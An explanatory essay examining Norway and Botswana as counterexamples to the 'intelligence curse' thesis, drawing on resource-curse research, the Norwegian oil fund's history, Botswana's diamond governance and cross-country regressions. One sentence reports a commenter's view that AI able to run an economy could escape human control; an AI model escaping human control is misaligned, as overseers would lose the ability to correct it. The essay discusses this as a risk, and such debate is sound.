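# Norway as a counterexample to the "intelligence curse"

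## The argument from oil states and the objection from Norway

The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that governments and companies will stop investing in ordinary people once they get their income from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and no longer need people's work. AGI here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Luke Drago named the idea in his January 2025 essay *The Intelligence Curse*, and that April he and Rudolf Laine expanded it into a series of essays with the same title. Their evidence is largely an analogy with countries that depend on oil or minerals, many of which neglect their citizens. Norway is the main counterexample, because it has a great deal of oil but is a rich, stable democracy whose people have shared in the money. Botswana, which used diamonds to climb out of poverty and stayed democratic, is a weaker counterexample.

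### From oil to AGI

Drago and Laine start by asking why "powerful actors", which they define as states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape other people's lives, look after anybody. They see two motives, both self-interested. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can endanger an actor's hold on power by voting or by credibly threatening revolt.

The money motive explains much of what a modern state does. A government that taxes a varied economy can take only a share of what people produce, so past some point it gains more by making them productive than by raising tax rates. It therefore provides schools, roads, reliable courts, protection for speech, and safety nets that let people take risks. Citizens who have these things are also better placed to demand more. Firms behave in much the same way when they need scarce staff, which is why Silicon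 Valley companies have paid for their programmers' meals and laundry. Laine, whom Drago quotes at length, claims that the interests of states and their people have been unusually closely aligned since the industrial revolution, whereas feudal rulers did best by squeezing illiterate peasants to pay for wars.

Oil can cut the link between a government's income and its people's work. A rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, above the cost of producing it, and a rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its citizens' work. The resource curse is the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, worse government or less democracy than comparable countries. Richard Auty coined the term in 1993, according to the economist Paul Krugman, who calls the proposition "familiar though controversial". Michael Ross, in *Politics of the resource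 curse*, notes that hundreds of studies report such harm in developing countries, including corruption, weak bureaucracies, fewer women in paid work and a higher risk of civil war.

Drago and Laine single out incentives among the many proposed causes of the resource curse. Better schools do not raise oil revenue, so a ruler who lives on oil needs to spend only enough to extract it and get it to port. Their example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is not a very good example, because untapped minerals generate no rent for anyone and the World Bank passage they quote blames war, upheaval and authoritarian rule.

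The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog offer a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource rents between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would govern them for decades took over. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. The rate fell by 94% in Oman and 59% in Equatorial Guinea, although their rents were similar and neither was a democracy.

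Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judge the threats to their rule. They argue that rulers with oil keep the money within a narrow circle unless a credible threat of revolt makes them build a welfare state. On this account, ordinary Omanis gained a great deal even though the state had little financial reason to help them. Drago and Laine do not call this an escape from the curse, because the incentive to neglect people remains and a regime that has bought its people off can return to repression.

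This is why their case about AGI needs both motives to fail. They expect AI companies to become the new rentiers, selling machine labour to employers who used to hire people, while states live on taxes from those companies. The money motive would then fade even more than it does in oil states, which still need some people to work the wells. They also expect AI to let governments spot nearly every serious threat to their power, and cheap autonomous drones to defeat the remaining uprisings, so rulers would have less to fear than Oman's sultan did.

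### Norway in Drago and Laine's own texts

In the January essay, Drago lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as rentier states that get most of their earnings from resources. In a footnote, he promises a later post on why Oman and Norway became expansive welfare states, and says Oman's model will not solve the intelligence curse, "but Norway's might". Near the end, he writes that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse", but adds that governments are not ready. He has since marked the essay as out of date and directs readers to the April series.

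The April chapter "Defining the Intelligence Curse" keeps the list of four and discusses Norway in much more detail. Drago and Laine call Norway's record a "resource miracle" and write that the country broke the curse "through excellent governance alone", but they warn against relying on it as a model. Norway had a strong democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, they write, citing the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden. They conclude that this path is "narrow and ever-shrinking", because few states are as democratic, as functional or as free of corruption, and by 2024 freedom had declined worldwide for 19 years in a row.

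They do not abandon it, however. Their two ways out are still a diversified economy and institutions that keep control of the resource, and they cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political damage of an oil discovery. They write that democracy is "likely a necessary precondition" for breaking the intelligence curse. Between January and April, they did change how far they expect others to manage what Norway did. They also softened their general claim a little, from saying in January that rentier states ended in abject poverty for all but a few "in most cases" to saying in April that this happened "in many cases".

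Drago and Laine say that Norway gets most of its earnings from resources, but later in the same chapter they put oil at about 30% of its state revenue, compared with 75% for Saudi Arabia and about a third from mining for Congo. The first claim does hold for exports, since the Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports figures from around 2010 in which raw materials made up 62% of Norway's exports and 66% of Botswana's. But the argument depends on public revenue, because a government loses its financial interest in taxpayers only when it can do without their taxes. Norway's government can't, since it raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. Norway is therefore a weaker test of the theory than its reputation as an oil state suggests.

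The same figure weakens a warning sign proposed by Drago and Laine. They say the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than like the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, where corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Yet by their own numbers, Norway and Congo depend on resources to nearly the same extent, though their people live very different lives. A shift in revenue may show that the incentive has changed, but it can't show whether the people have lost out.

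### What critics infer from Norway

The most modest point someone can make by citing Norway is that the resource curse is not a law. Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy (2015), in *Resource Curse Revisited*, report that critics of the theory point to Botswana, Chile and Malaysia as countries that avoided the curse, and dispute the methods behind the theory, though they themselves think the curse "has not been lifted". ISS Africa's *Botswana has valued good governance as much as diamonds* calls the country a "remarkable counter-example", one of the world's poorest at independence in 1966 and upper-middle-income for nearly two decades now. The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues more narrowly that past experience in Norway, Australia, Chile and the United States does not support the idea that growing oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing.

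None of these writers is responding to Drago and Laine, whose chapter does not discuss Botswana. Drago and Laine write about tendencies and defaults, which a handful of exceptions does not refute. But the exceptions do raise a question about the mechanism. If oil revenue removes a government's reason to care about its citizens, it should do so in Norway as well as in Saudi Arabia, and the theory of the rentier state does not by itself explain why the two countries turned out differently.

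The usual explanation leads to the bolder claim that good institutions (courts, elections, a competent civil service, a free press) can override the incentive. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes this argument from Norway's oil fund. It grants that petroleum rents differ from AI rents, but concludes that durable state capacity can turn concentrated rents into broad public assets.

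A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, expected Norway to remain a democracy even if resource rents rose to 95% of its GDP, and to redistribute so much that its poorest tenth would live better than the richest tenth in any major Western country today. When someone raised Congo and Nigeria as the more common outcome, the commenter replied that the claim concerned countries that were already rich and democratic before the money came, and that the record for those countries was "100% (1/1)". The commenter admitted that one country is a small sample and that Norway's rents are nowhere near 95% of GDP. But Caselli and Andrea Tesei likewise find no effect of windfalls on the political system of democracies in *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, a study of a large panel of countries.

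Another participant thought this got the order of causes wrong. They argued that ideology can resist material incentives for a while but not under sustained pressure, and that after some years or decades those in control would start asking why they support people they do not need. This is a real disagreement, and Norway's example cannot settle it because its institutions have never faced a complete loss of the financial motive for supporting people.

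Some writers avoid the difficulty by leaving Norway out. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that a model processes), repeats the analogy using Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as its examples of rentier states, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality, which by 2010 was less than a third of the regional average. The paper also urges governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so. This advice makes sense only if a law can outlast the incentive that produced it, which is what admirers of Norway believe.

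Another argument is that the countries that lead in AI today look more like Norway before oil than like Congo. A reader of Drago's January essay made this case on LessWrong, noting that many failed rentier states were poor or badly organised before they found their resource. It is easier to keep people poor than to take away an income they already have, and easier not to build a school than to tell a generation that it can no longer attend one. The reader added that if AI rents are as large as Drago expects, paying for modest welfare might look like a cheap way to stop society from breaking down.

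This seems to be the best of the arguments from Norway, because the analogy with oil states leaves out the fact that most of them never provided the schools and salaries that an AI-rich state would have to withdraw. But the argument depends on popular resistance making withdrawal hard, and Drago and Laine expect AGI to make resistance ineffective. The argument also fits the United States much better than China, which is also a leader in AI but is not a democracy.

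An unsigned blog post, *ai windfall*, defends the same optimism with a long list of cases, including Botswana, which is rarely mentioned in the debate about AI. It counts 32 windfalls that went well, 74 that failed and 10 borderline cases. Of the successes, 26 were in "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), where people trust strangers and power belongs to offices more than to families. The author infers that Western countries will share the gains from AI, since no WEIRD country has let a windfall go to a small clique. The tally deserves little weight, because the author sorted the cases and explains away any that don't fit, which leaves a rule that predicts very little. The author attributes Botswana's success to its keeping the British civil service and to most of its people seeing themselves as one extended Tswana family, and says Argentina was no longer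 WEIRD after about 1920.

### Whether the comparison proves anything

In a comment on the April series, Simon Lermen objected to comparing Norway with Congo. He does not believe the standard story of the resource curse, and he thinks the two countries differ in too many other ways to be useful examples. As an example of the textbook account, he quoted an answer from o3, an OpenAI model, that Norway had strong institutions and Congo weak governance. He thinks this account omits key factors and "never comes close to proving" that good institutions alone made the difference. If he is right, the comparison cannot show either that oil money corrupts governments or that good government prevents the harm.

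Lermen also doubted the wider scenario, arguing that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control. One of the series' authors replied that they were describing a class of concerns that could arise in many scenarios, and asked what he thought the correct story of the resource curse was. Drago followed up with passages from the scholarly literature. The historian Frederick Cooper describes oil as a "spigot economy", in which whoever controls the tap collects the rent and hardly anyone else needs to work. The sociologist Miguel Centeno recounts how Peru grew rich from exporting guano in the nineteenth century and abolished other taxes, which let the state survive with little contact with society.

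These passages show that respected scholars have argued for the mechanism and that it has some historical support. They do not answer Lermen's point about comparing two countries that differ in nearly everything. In the longest passage, the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes what the state can do, so countries that depend on the same export come to have similar states "unless significant state building has occurred prior to" the arrival of that export. Norway falls under this exception, so it does not contradict Karl's theory. But anyone who applies the theory to AGI has to say which of today's states have already done enough state building to fall under the exception too.

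## What happened in Norway and Botswana

Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to institutions that were already strong when it found oil. The order of events supports this, although the oil fund came much later than most accounts of the "Norwegian model" suggest. Botswana fits their explanation less well, because it was newly independent and one of the poorest countries in the world when it found diamonds.

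### Norway before oil

Norway was not rich in 1900. As Mehlum, Moene and Torvik report in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (2011), its income per person was 40% below Denmark's, and it lived largely by exporting timber and fish. But it had adopted a constitution in 1814, and by 1913 all adult men and women could vote. Wider voting rights brought farmers, workers and remote districts into parliament, where they could block attempts by any narrow group to grab the country's resources. Industry also produced a strong labour movement, which wanted ordinary people to share the wealth from those resources.

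By the time oil companies arrived, Norwegian officials had about sixty years of practice, gained in hydropower, in using foreign capital without giving up control. When foreign investors began buying up waterfalls in the early twentieth century, parliament passed concession laws that required them to get a licence. Private licences ran for a limited period, after which the waterfall and the power station went to the state without payment. *Avoiding the resource curse* (Sanders and Sandvik, 2015) describes Norwegian policy since then as strongly regulated and nationalist about resources, but pragmatic.

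### From the first strike to a working fund

Norway's government claimed the continental shelf on 14 June 1963, before anyone knew whether it held oil. Esso drilled the first exploration well three years later, and on 23 December 1969 it became clear that Phillips had struck oil at Ekofisk, then the largest offshore field ever found. These dates come from *The Lehmkuhl Lecture 2013* (Slyngstad, 2013), a history of the oil model by the fund's chief executive at the time.

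Norway began producing oil in 1971, the year parliament set out the principles that Norwegians call the "Ten Commandments" of oil policy. The principles required national control of all offshore activity, a state oil company and the growth of a domestic oil industry, for the benefit of the whole society. In 1972 parliament created the company, Statoil, and a separate petroleum directorate, so that the officials who regulated the industry did not also sell the oil.

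Norway needed the foreign companies to get started, so it did not nationalise them, but it required them to include Norwegian firms in their projects. Mehlum and colleagues call this rule risky because it could easily have led to permanent favouritism and low productivity, but within about ten years the Norwegian firms had caught up with the best in the world.

The state also took most of the profit. According to Slyngstad, by the end of 2012 about 37% of all revenue from Norwegian oil and gas had gone to costs, and the state had received 48%, or roughly three-quarters of what remained after costs.

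Saving the money took much longer. A government committee first suggested an oil fund in 1983, but it did not assume that politicians would be able to leave the money alone. Parliament passed the law creating the fund on 22 June 1990, during a recession. The fund stayed empty for the next few years because the government paid in its oil revenue and then withdrew all of it to cover the budget deficit. The government made the first net deposit, of 2 billion kroner, on 31 May 1996.

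Norway passed a law creating the fund 20 years after the discovery of oil, and the fund began operating 26 years after it. The spending rule came later, in 2001, when parliament agreed that the government should normally withdraw no more than the fund's expected long-run return, which was then estimated at 4% a year and has since been lowered to 3%. The fund therefore can't explain why oil did not ruin Norway in the 1970s and 1980s. Whatever protected the country in those decades was already in place or developed through ordinary politics.

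Norway's good sense does not fully explain the fund either. The historian Einar Lie titled his account of its origins *Learning by Failing*, and *Tales and theories as levers of expert influence* (Øvald, Tranøy and Raknes, 2024) attributes much of economists' influence over the fund to skilful framing and moral argument.

### Why Norwegians got the money

Holden (2013), in *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway*, concentrates on how the state managed its petroleum revenue. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik focus on the institutions that were in place earlier. They argue that a large new stream of rent draws ambitious people into production if the law protects property and officials are honest, and into fighting over the money if not. Norway industrialised early and found oil late, so it already had sound institutions when the money came.

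They also give some of the credit to geology. Oil is usually easy to loot because it is valuable and concentrated in a few places, but rebels and local strongmen find it much harder to seize a platform in the North Sea than a well on land. Drilling in deep, rough water also forced Norway to develop engineering skills it lacked in the early 1970s, which its companies later sold abroad, for example in Angola. A country with easily extracted desert oil would not have had the same push to train people.

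Their explanation of why the money went into public services is more relevant to the intelligence curse, because it relies on votes and not on the state's need for taxpayers. Suppose oil brings in $1,000 per person. If the state spends it on services that everyone uses equally, each citizen gets $1,000 worth. If it cuts a flat income tax instead, someone on half the average income saves $500, while someone on twice the average saves $2,000. A few very high incomes pull up the average, so most people earn less than that and gain more from services than from tax cuts.

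Mehlum and colleagues admit that they have not properly tested this theory. They note that Norway's public services and transfers grew considerably after 1970, but they also did so in many European countries without much oil. Petrol prices are more informative. Many oil exporters sell petrol cheaply at home, a highly visible benefit to car owners. In late 2006, Norway had the highest petrol price of any net oil exporter and also the highest public health spending as a share of GDP.

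Norway's oil policy stayed on much the same course between 1970 and 2011, even though the cabinet changed 15 times and 13 of those changes moved power between the left and the centre-right. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik suggest that parties which expect to lose office soon have good reason to seek agreements that their opponents will keep. Unions and employers' associations also watched the government and each other, and union branches inside the oil companies could speak up about corruption.

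Norway also kept a financial motive for investing in people. Between the 1950s and 2006, women's participation in the labour market rose from below 40% to nearly 80%, helped by subsidised higher education and public childcare. The expanding welfare state needed nurses and teachers, and the oil industry needed engineers.

Even in Norway, good institutions did not guarantee good management of every natural resource. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* praises the country's handling of oil and hydropower but says its management of fish "has left much to be desired". Mehlum, Moene and Torvik doubt that other countries can simply copy the fund. It works because most Norwegians prefer services to tax cuts, care about later generations and trust the government with the money. They write that in many poor countries none of these conditions holds.

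### How much oil added to Norwegian income

Norway trailed Denmark and Sweden in output per person for decades, but had overtaken both by the 1990s. Røed Larsen argues in *Escaping the Resource Curse and the Dutch Disease* that oil alone cannot explain this, and also credits economic policy and institutions. (Dutch disease is the damage a resource boom can do to other exporters by driving up wages and the exchange rate.) Measuring oil's contribution requires an estimate of how rich Norway would have become without it.

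Mideksa (2012), in *The Economic Impact of Natural Resources*, made such an estimate by comparing Norway with a synthetic control, a weighted average of similar countries without oil. He started with 12 such countries in the OECD and used an algorithm to find the mix that best matched Norway before 1971 on income, investment, schooling, employment, trade and inflation. The result was 44% Belgium, 28.5% Australia, 15% Switzerland and 12.5% Iceland. Norway's neighbours Sweden and Finland got no weight.

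Income in this imaginary Norway stayed close to income in the real one until 1971, and from about 1974 the real one pulled ahead. The gap averaged 11% in the late 1970s and 37% in the late 1990s. From 1974 to 2007 it averaged 24%, so oil accounted for about a fifth of Norway's actual income, in line with Mideksa's main estimate of 20%.

Mideksa then tested the result. When he pretended that Norway had found oil in 1960 or 1965, no gap appeared. He also pretended that the comparison countries had found oil in 1971, and among those that the method could match well, none showed a gap as large as Norway's. Removing any one of the four countries from the mix made little difference. The gap also grew as Norway produced more petroleum.

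These are good checks, although the match was not perfect. Before 1971, private investment made up 31% of GDP in Norway but 25% in its synthetic twin, so Norway might have grown somewhat faster even without oil. GDP is also a poor measure of what Drago and Laine care about, because it counts the value of every barrel no matter who keeps the money. Much of the gap would have appeared even if a small clique had stolen the proceeds. The study is strong evidence against the idea that oil made Norway poorer, but it does little to explain why ordinary Norwegians benefited. Mideksa also warns that Norway may be exceptional.

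The estimate does suggest that Norway would have been a rich country even without oil, which sets it apart from many other oil states.

### Norway with a $2 trillion fund

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is nearly 4 million kroner for each resident. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) describes it as the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, at more than $2 trillion. The spending rule lets the government take out 3% a year, which is about 660 billion kroner.

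This income depends on foreign shares, bonds and property, and hardly at all on Norwegians' work. It will probably outlast the oil. Mehlum and colleagues expect Norway's spending of oil money to peak only after production ends, because the permitted spending grows with the fund. Norwegian institutions may therefore not yet have faced their hardest test.

Views differ on how well the spending rule has worked. A commission appointed by the Norwegian government concluded that it largely protects the budget from short-term swings in petroleum revenue. The Economic Research Forum (2018) finds both strengths and weaknesses in the rule, and advises Middle Eastern countries to apply such a rule more flexibly so that government spending does not amplify booms and busts. It cites a paper by Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud subtitled "Procyclical Despite a Rule".

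Mork, in *The Long Norwegian Boom*, argues that Norway's escape from Dutch disease did not last. Between 2000 and 2019, oil companies spent heavily on Norwegian suppliers, and wages and product prices on the mainland rose much faster than in Sweden, although productivity trends were similar. The state was supposed to collect all of the resource rent, but Mork concludes that about half of it went elsewhere. Iacono finds that oil also raised the share of income going to the richest Norwegians, though other estimates using the same method show no such effect.

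The economist Martin Bech Holte took the worry further in a 2025 book, arguing that oil wealth has weakened both people's effort and the state's discipline over spending. Other economists have disputed his account. Even if he is right that the state spends too freely on its people, that is nearly the opposite of the problem Drago and Laine predict. But a country can avoid neglecting its citizens and still handle its wealth badly, and Sanders and Sandvik think it is hard to say whether Norway has escaped the resource curse while it still relies on oil and gas.

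### Botswana before diamonds

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, chiefs in the Tswana kingdoms of what is now Botswana allocated land and owned large herds, but they had to discuss public business in the kgotla, an assembly of adult men where commoners could criticise them. Other peoples in the region also had assemblies, but generally used them for ceremonies and rarely to debate policy. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *An African Success Story*, see the kgotla as an early limit on rulers' power. Tswana society was still unequal. Rich men lent cattle to poorer ones and expected political support in return.

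Britain declared a protectorate in 1885, mainly to keep the Germans and Boers out and secure a road north. It expected to hand the territory to South Africa, so it spent little and mostly left the chiefs and assemblies alone. In 1895 three chiefs travelled to Britain and helped stop Cecil Rhodes's company from taking over. But colonial rule still did harm, because new taxes pushed men into South Africa's mines, and by 1943 nearly half of the men aged 15 to 44 were working abroad.

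At independence in 1966, Botswana looked more like Congo than Norway by almost any economic measure. It had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates. British transfers paid for half of government spending, and only a quarter of civil servants were from Botswana.

Botswana's first president, Seretse Khama, had been heir to the largest Tswana chieftaincy but renounced his claim. He led the Botswana Democratic Party, a coalition of chiefs, cattle owners, teachers and officials that had won the first election in 1965. His government took powers away from the chiefs and kept foreign civil servants until qualified Batswana could replace them.

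In 1967 Botswana passed a law that transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state. The main diamond deposits lay under the land of Khama's own people, who gave up a fortune. Khama and the diamond company De Beers probably already knew roughly where the diamonds were, so he may have written the rules with the windfall in mind.

### Botswana with diamonds

Botswana began receiving large diamond revenues in the mid-1970s. In 1975 the government used a clause in its agreement with De Beers to renegotiate the terms, and secured half of the profits. It put the money into roads, schools and health, and saved enough that it did not have to cut spending when it could not sell any diamonds for six months in the early 1980s. The economy grew by 7.7% a year between 1965 and 1998, doubling about every nine years. By 1998 Botswana's income per person was almost four times the African average.

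Acemoglu and colleagues argue that good policy suited the people in power. As many as two-thirds of the members of Botswana's early National Assembly owned large or medium-sized herds, so they gained personally from roads, cattle vaccines and access to European beef markets. This explains the first years well, but by the mid-1970s diamonds brought in far more than cattle, and the elite could have seized the new money.

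They think it did not do so for two reasons. Inherited institutions limited what leaders could get away with, and the ruling coalition was so broad that most powerful groups already had a share of the diamond money and did not want to risk losing it by fighting. On this view the diamonds strengthened Botswana's institutions, the reverse of the resource curse. The party also responded to voters. After losing ground in 1969 it launched a large rural investment programme, and after another setback in 1994 it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18.

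Botswana's success had serious limits. Income inequality was about as high as in South Africa and barely changed between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, and many migrants from the countryside could not find work. By 2001 perhaps 25–30% of adults had HIV, which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson call a probable failure of public policy. Critics accused the government of treating the San minority ruthlessly. The same party won every election until 2024, when it lost and gave up power. By then a slump in the diamond market was straining the public finances, leaving the new government with much less of the income that had made the old bargain easy to keep.

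### Why Botswana is harder to explain away

Drago and Laine can set Norway aside as a rich, mature democracy with advantages that few states share, but that explanation doesn't fit Botswana. When Botswana became independent, it had held one national election and had very little money. It also depended more heavily on diamonds, which made up around 40% of its output at the turn of the century, than Norway did on oil. If resource rent removes a ruler's reason to invest in people, Botswana should have been especially vulnerable.

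Defenders of the theory could reply that the kgotla was a strong institution too, but this would make the theory harder to test. *Botswana as a Role Model for Country Success* (Robinson, 2009) supports the reply by tracing the country's success to 200 years of Tswana state-building. But in 1966 few people would have listed Botswana among the countries with institutions strong enough to handle great wealth, and most analysts dismissed it as a pool of labour for South Africa. If we can recognise strong institutions only after a country has succeeded, they are not much use for predicting which countries will succeed.

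Comparing Botswana with Lesotho makes the institutional explanation more convincing. Lesotho's people are close relatives of the Tswana and had the same assemblies, but British policy and wars with the Boers concentrated power in a paramount chief. When the ruling party lost the 1970 election, its leader staged a coup. Côte d'Ivoire's leaders had a personal stake in cocoa and coffee, much as Botswana's had in cattle, but they damaged the economy to hold on to power. A personal stake in the economy does not seem to have been enough without limits on what rulers could do.

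Still, Acemoglu and colleagues call their account a conjecture and say they could not test it statistically. They chose the comparison countries themselves, and Lesotho lacked both Botswana's diamond wealth and its limits on chiefs. They believe no single factor would have been enough and Khama's decisions mattered a great deal. A different president might have left the diamonds with his own tribe and set off a struggle between tribes.

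Norway had democracy, an honest civil service, strong unions, early industry and offshore oil all at once, so we also cannot tell from its history which of them it could have done without. The two histories do show that a government can receive enormous rents and keep investing in its people for decades, and that it does not have to start out rich.

Norway and Botswana don't show how often resource-rich countries succeed. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not*, writes that "for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana", but this illustrates the variety of outcomes and is not a count. The most obvious thing the two successes share is that both governments settled who owned the resource before much money came in. That may not explain their success, because Nigeria's oil also belongs to the state by law. Researchers have to compare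 many more countries to find out which features separate the successes from the failures.

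## What comparisons across countries and districts show

Large comparisons partly support Drago and Laine's view that the outcome depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Resources seem to do less harm where institutions are good. But several of the main studies can't show that the good institutions came first, and one finds that resource income slowly weakens the institutions that restrain governments.

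### Producers and grabbers

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik turned the institutional argument into a model in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), five years before their study of Norway. In the model, a country has a limited number of entrepreneurs, and each becomes either a producer, who runs a modern firm, or a "grabber", who works full time at capturing resource rent, for instance through corruption. Institutional quality is the rent a producer gets as a fraction of what a grabber gets. It ranges from 0, where grabbers take all the rent, to 1, where producers and grabbers get the same amount and nobody gains by giving up a business to grab.

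Entrepreneurs either run firms or seek rents, whichever pays better. They all run firms if institutional quality is at least R / (R + P), where R is the total rent and P is the profit they would make if they all did so. The required quality is 0.25 if the rent is a third as large as those profits, and 0.9 if it is nine times as large. Institutions that cope with a small windfall may therefore fail under a large one.

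Below that threshold, extra rent makes the country poorer. Some producers leave their firms to grab a share of the rent, which reduces demand for what the other firms sell. Those firms then earn less, so more producers leave, and the country loses more in production than it gains in rent.

Mehlum and his co-authors tested this on 87 countries, using growth in income per person from 1965 to 1990. They measured resources by the share of primary exports in national income in 1970. Their index of institutions runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that a government will seize property or break contracts. After controlling for initial income, openness to trade and investment, they found:

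effect of resources on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

For a country with an institutional quality of 0.3, growth is lower by 0.97 percentage points a year if resource exports are larger by 10% of national income. That would leave the country about a fifth poorer after 25 years. For a country at 0.95, the same difference in exports raises growth by only 0.03 points. The curse disappears at 0.93 (14.34/15.40), a level that only 15 of the 87 countries reached, including Norway, the United States, Canada and Australia.

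Mehlum and colleagues also ran the regression with mineral production alone, leaving out crops and timber, and this result seems to give less support to Drago and Laine's claim that few states can follow Norway. The two coefficients became −17.71 and 29.43, so the curse disappears at an institutional quality of about 0.60. If that estimate is right, a country can have much worse institutions than Norway and still avoid slower growth.

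The results are not very robust. Without the African countries, the coefficient on institutional quality falls from 15.40 to 11.01 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Each country also gets a single institutional score for the whole period, so growth may have improved the institutions rather than the reverse. Other researchers tried to rule this out by predicting institutions from latitude and the share of people who speak a European language, and found much the same pattern. When they used the death rates of early European settlers instead, some estimates lost significance.

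The index also lumps very different institutions together. Torvik reports a study by Andersen and Aslaksen in which the resource curse affected presidential democracies but not parliamentary ones like Norway. Whether a democracy was presidential or parliamentary mattered more for growth than whether a country was democratic. Torvik says the reasons are poorly understood, but suggests that special interests may find it easier to capture a president than a government that needs parliament's continuing support.

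### Schooling and health

A country can grow without its government investing in ordinary people, so *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources* (Cabrales and Hauk, 2011) looks at education. In the model, politicians want to keep the resource rent for themselves but could lose it through an election or a revolution. Where institutions are weak, newcomers would struggle to run the state, so the incumbent fears revolution more than elections. Educated citizens would manage the resource better if they seized it, so the incumbent has a reason to hold education down. Where institutions are good, an educated opposition could govern well, and parties compete by subsidising education.

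A ruler in this model neglects schools out of fear of educated citizens. That is a bleaker motive than the one Drago and Laine describe, which is that rulers have no use for educated workers.

Cabrales and Hauk compared 59 countries in 2000. In the 39 with weaker institutions, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of oil and gas rents was associated with about 0.26 fewer years of schooling among people aged 25 and over. In the 20 with stronger institutions, the same rise was associated with 0.27 more years.

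The pattern fits the model, but the study doesn't establish that good institutions came before education. Most of these adults had left school long before 2000, while the study sorts countries by recent ratings of their institutions, so educated populations may have built the good institutions. Cabrales and Hauk call the evidence preliminary.

*The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) follows countries over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between them. In countries that were not already rich in resources, major discoveries since 1950 raised income per person and education and reduced infant mortality, but they also weakened democratic institutions. This fits poorly with Drago and Laine's argument, because on average schooling and health did not get worse as democratic institutions weakened. The average can still include countries like Equatorial Guinea, where people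 gained much less than the money would have allowed.

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog also tested their explanation of Oman's welfare state on data from around the world. Like Eibl and Hertog, Cabrales and Hauk start from a ruler who fears revolt, but they expect less education. Both could be right if such rulers buy loyalty with clinics and cash while spending less on schools.

### Windfalls in democracies and autocracies

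Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, reach the conclusion that Drago and Laine cite them for, but their evidence is weak. Their main test also concerns the peak of discoveries, after which a country's rate of new finds starts to fall. They suspect that rulers then tighten their control over the remaining oil.

Masi and Ricciuti used synthetic controls, the method Mideksa applied to Norway's income, to estimate how democratic 12 developing countries would have been without this peak. On average, the countries ended up 8% less democratic than estimated. The only two with high democracy scores beforehand, India and Colombia, showed no significant change. Norway was not in the sample.

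Two countries are too few to establish a rule, and the twins are not very convincing. Synthetic India is 52% Japan and 43% Costa Rica, which makes it more than five times as rich as the real India. Synthetic Colombia is 88% Spain. The real Colombia later scored about two points lower than its twin on a 21-point scale, but the difference could be due to chance. Masi and Ricciuti also dropped Malaysia, which had been fairly democratic, because they couldn't find a good match.

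Some of the apparent damage is also doubtful. The method implies that Vietnam would have become a democracy if its oil discoveries had not peaked in 1975. The communists won the war that year, which seems a much better explanation for one-party rule.

Caselli and Tesei provide better evidence that democracies can withstand a windfall. They studied 131 countries, including Norway and Botswana, between 1962 and 2009, and looked at whether each country's political system changed after the world price of its main export changed. Few countries can move that price by themselves, so a rise is close to an accidental windfall.

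Windfalls had no significant effect on democracies but made autocracies harsher, especially the less entrenched ones. On a scale from −10 for extreme autocracy to +10 for full democracy, a 10% price rise eventually lowered the score of a country at −2 by 1.65 points and that of a country at −6 by only 0.8 points. Caselli and Tesei explain that a windfall makes power more valuable, so rulers spend more on keeping it, but extra repression achieves less in a country that is already very repressive.

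Caselli and Tesei counted every country with a score of 0 or more as a democracy, so a country could be in the group that held up without having institutions like Norway's. This suggests that more countries could follow Drago and Laine's path than they imply. But the study relates price changes over three years to political change soon afterwards, and could miss damage that builds up over decades. Caselli and Tesei also note that Venezuela has moved between democracy and autocracy in step with the oil price, which suggests that not every democracy is safe.

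Democracies also seem to manage resource money more carefully. Arezki and Bruckner found that in more than 93 countries between 1970 and 2007, higher export prices led democracies, but not autocracies, to reduce their foreign debt significantly. Torvik compares savings after subtracting the value of the resources each country used up. Between 1972 and 2000, Norway saved 17% of its national income and Botswana 33%, while Nigeria's rate was −22% and Saudi Arabia's −21.5%. He warns that overspending may be a result of economic failure as well as a cause.

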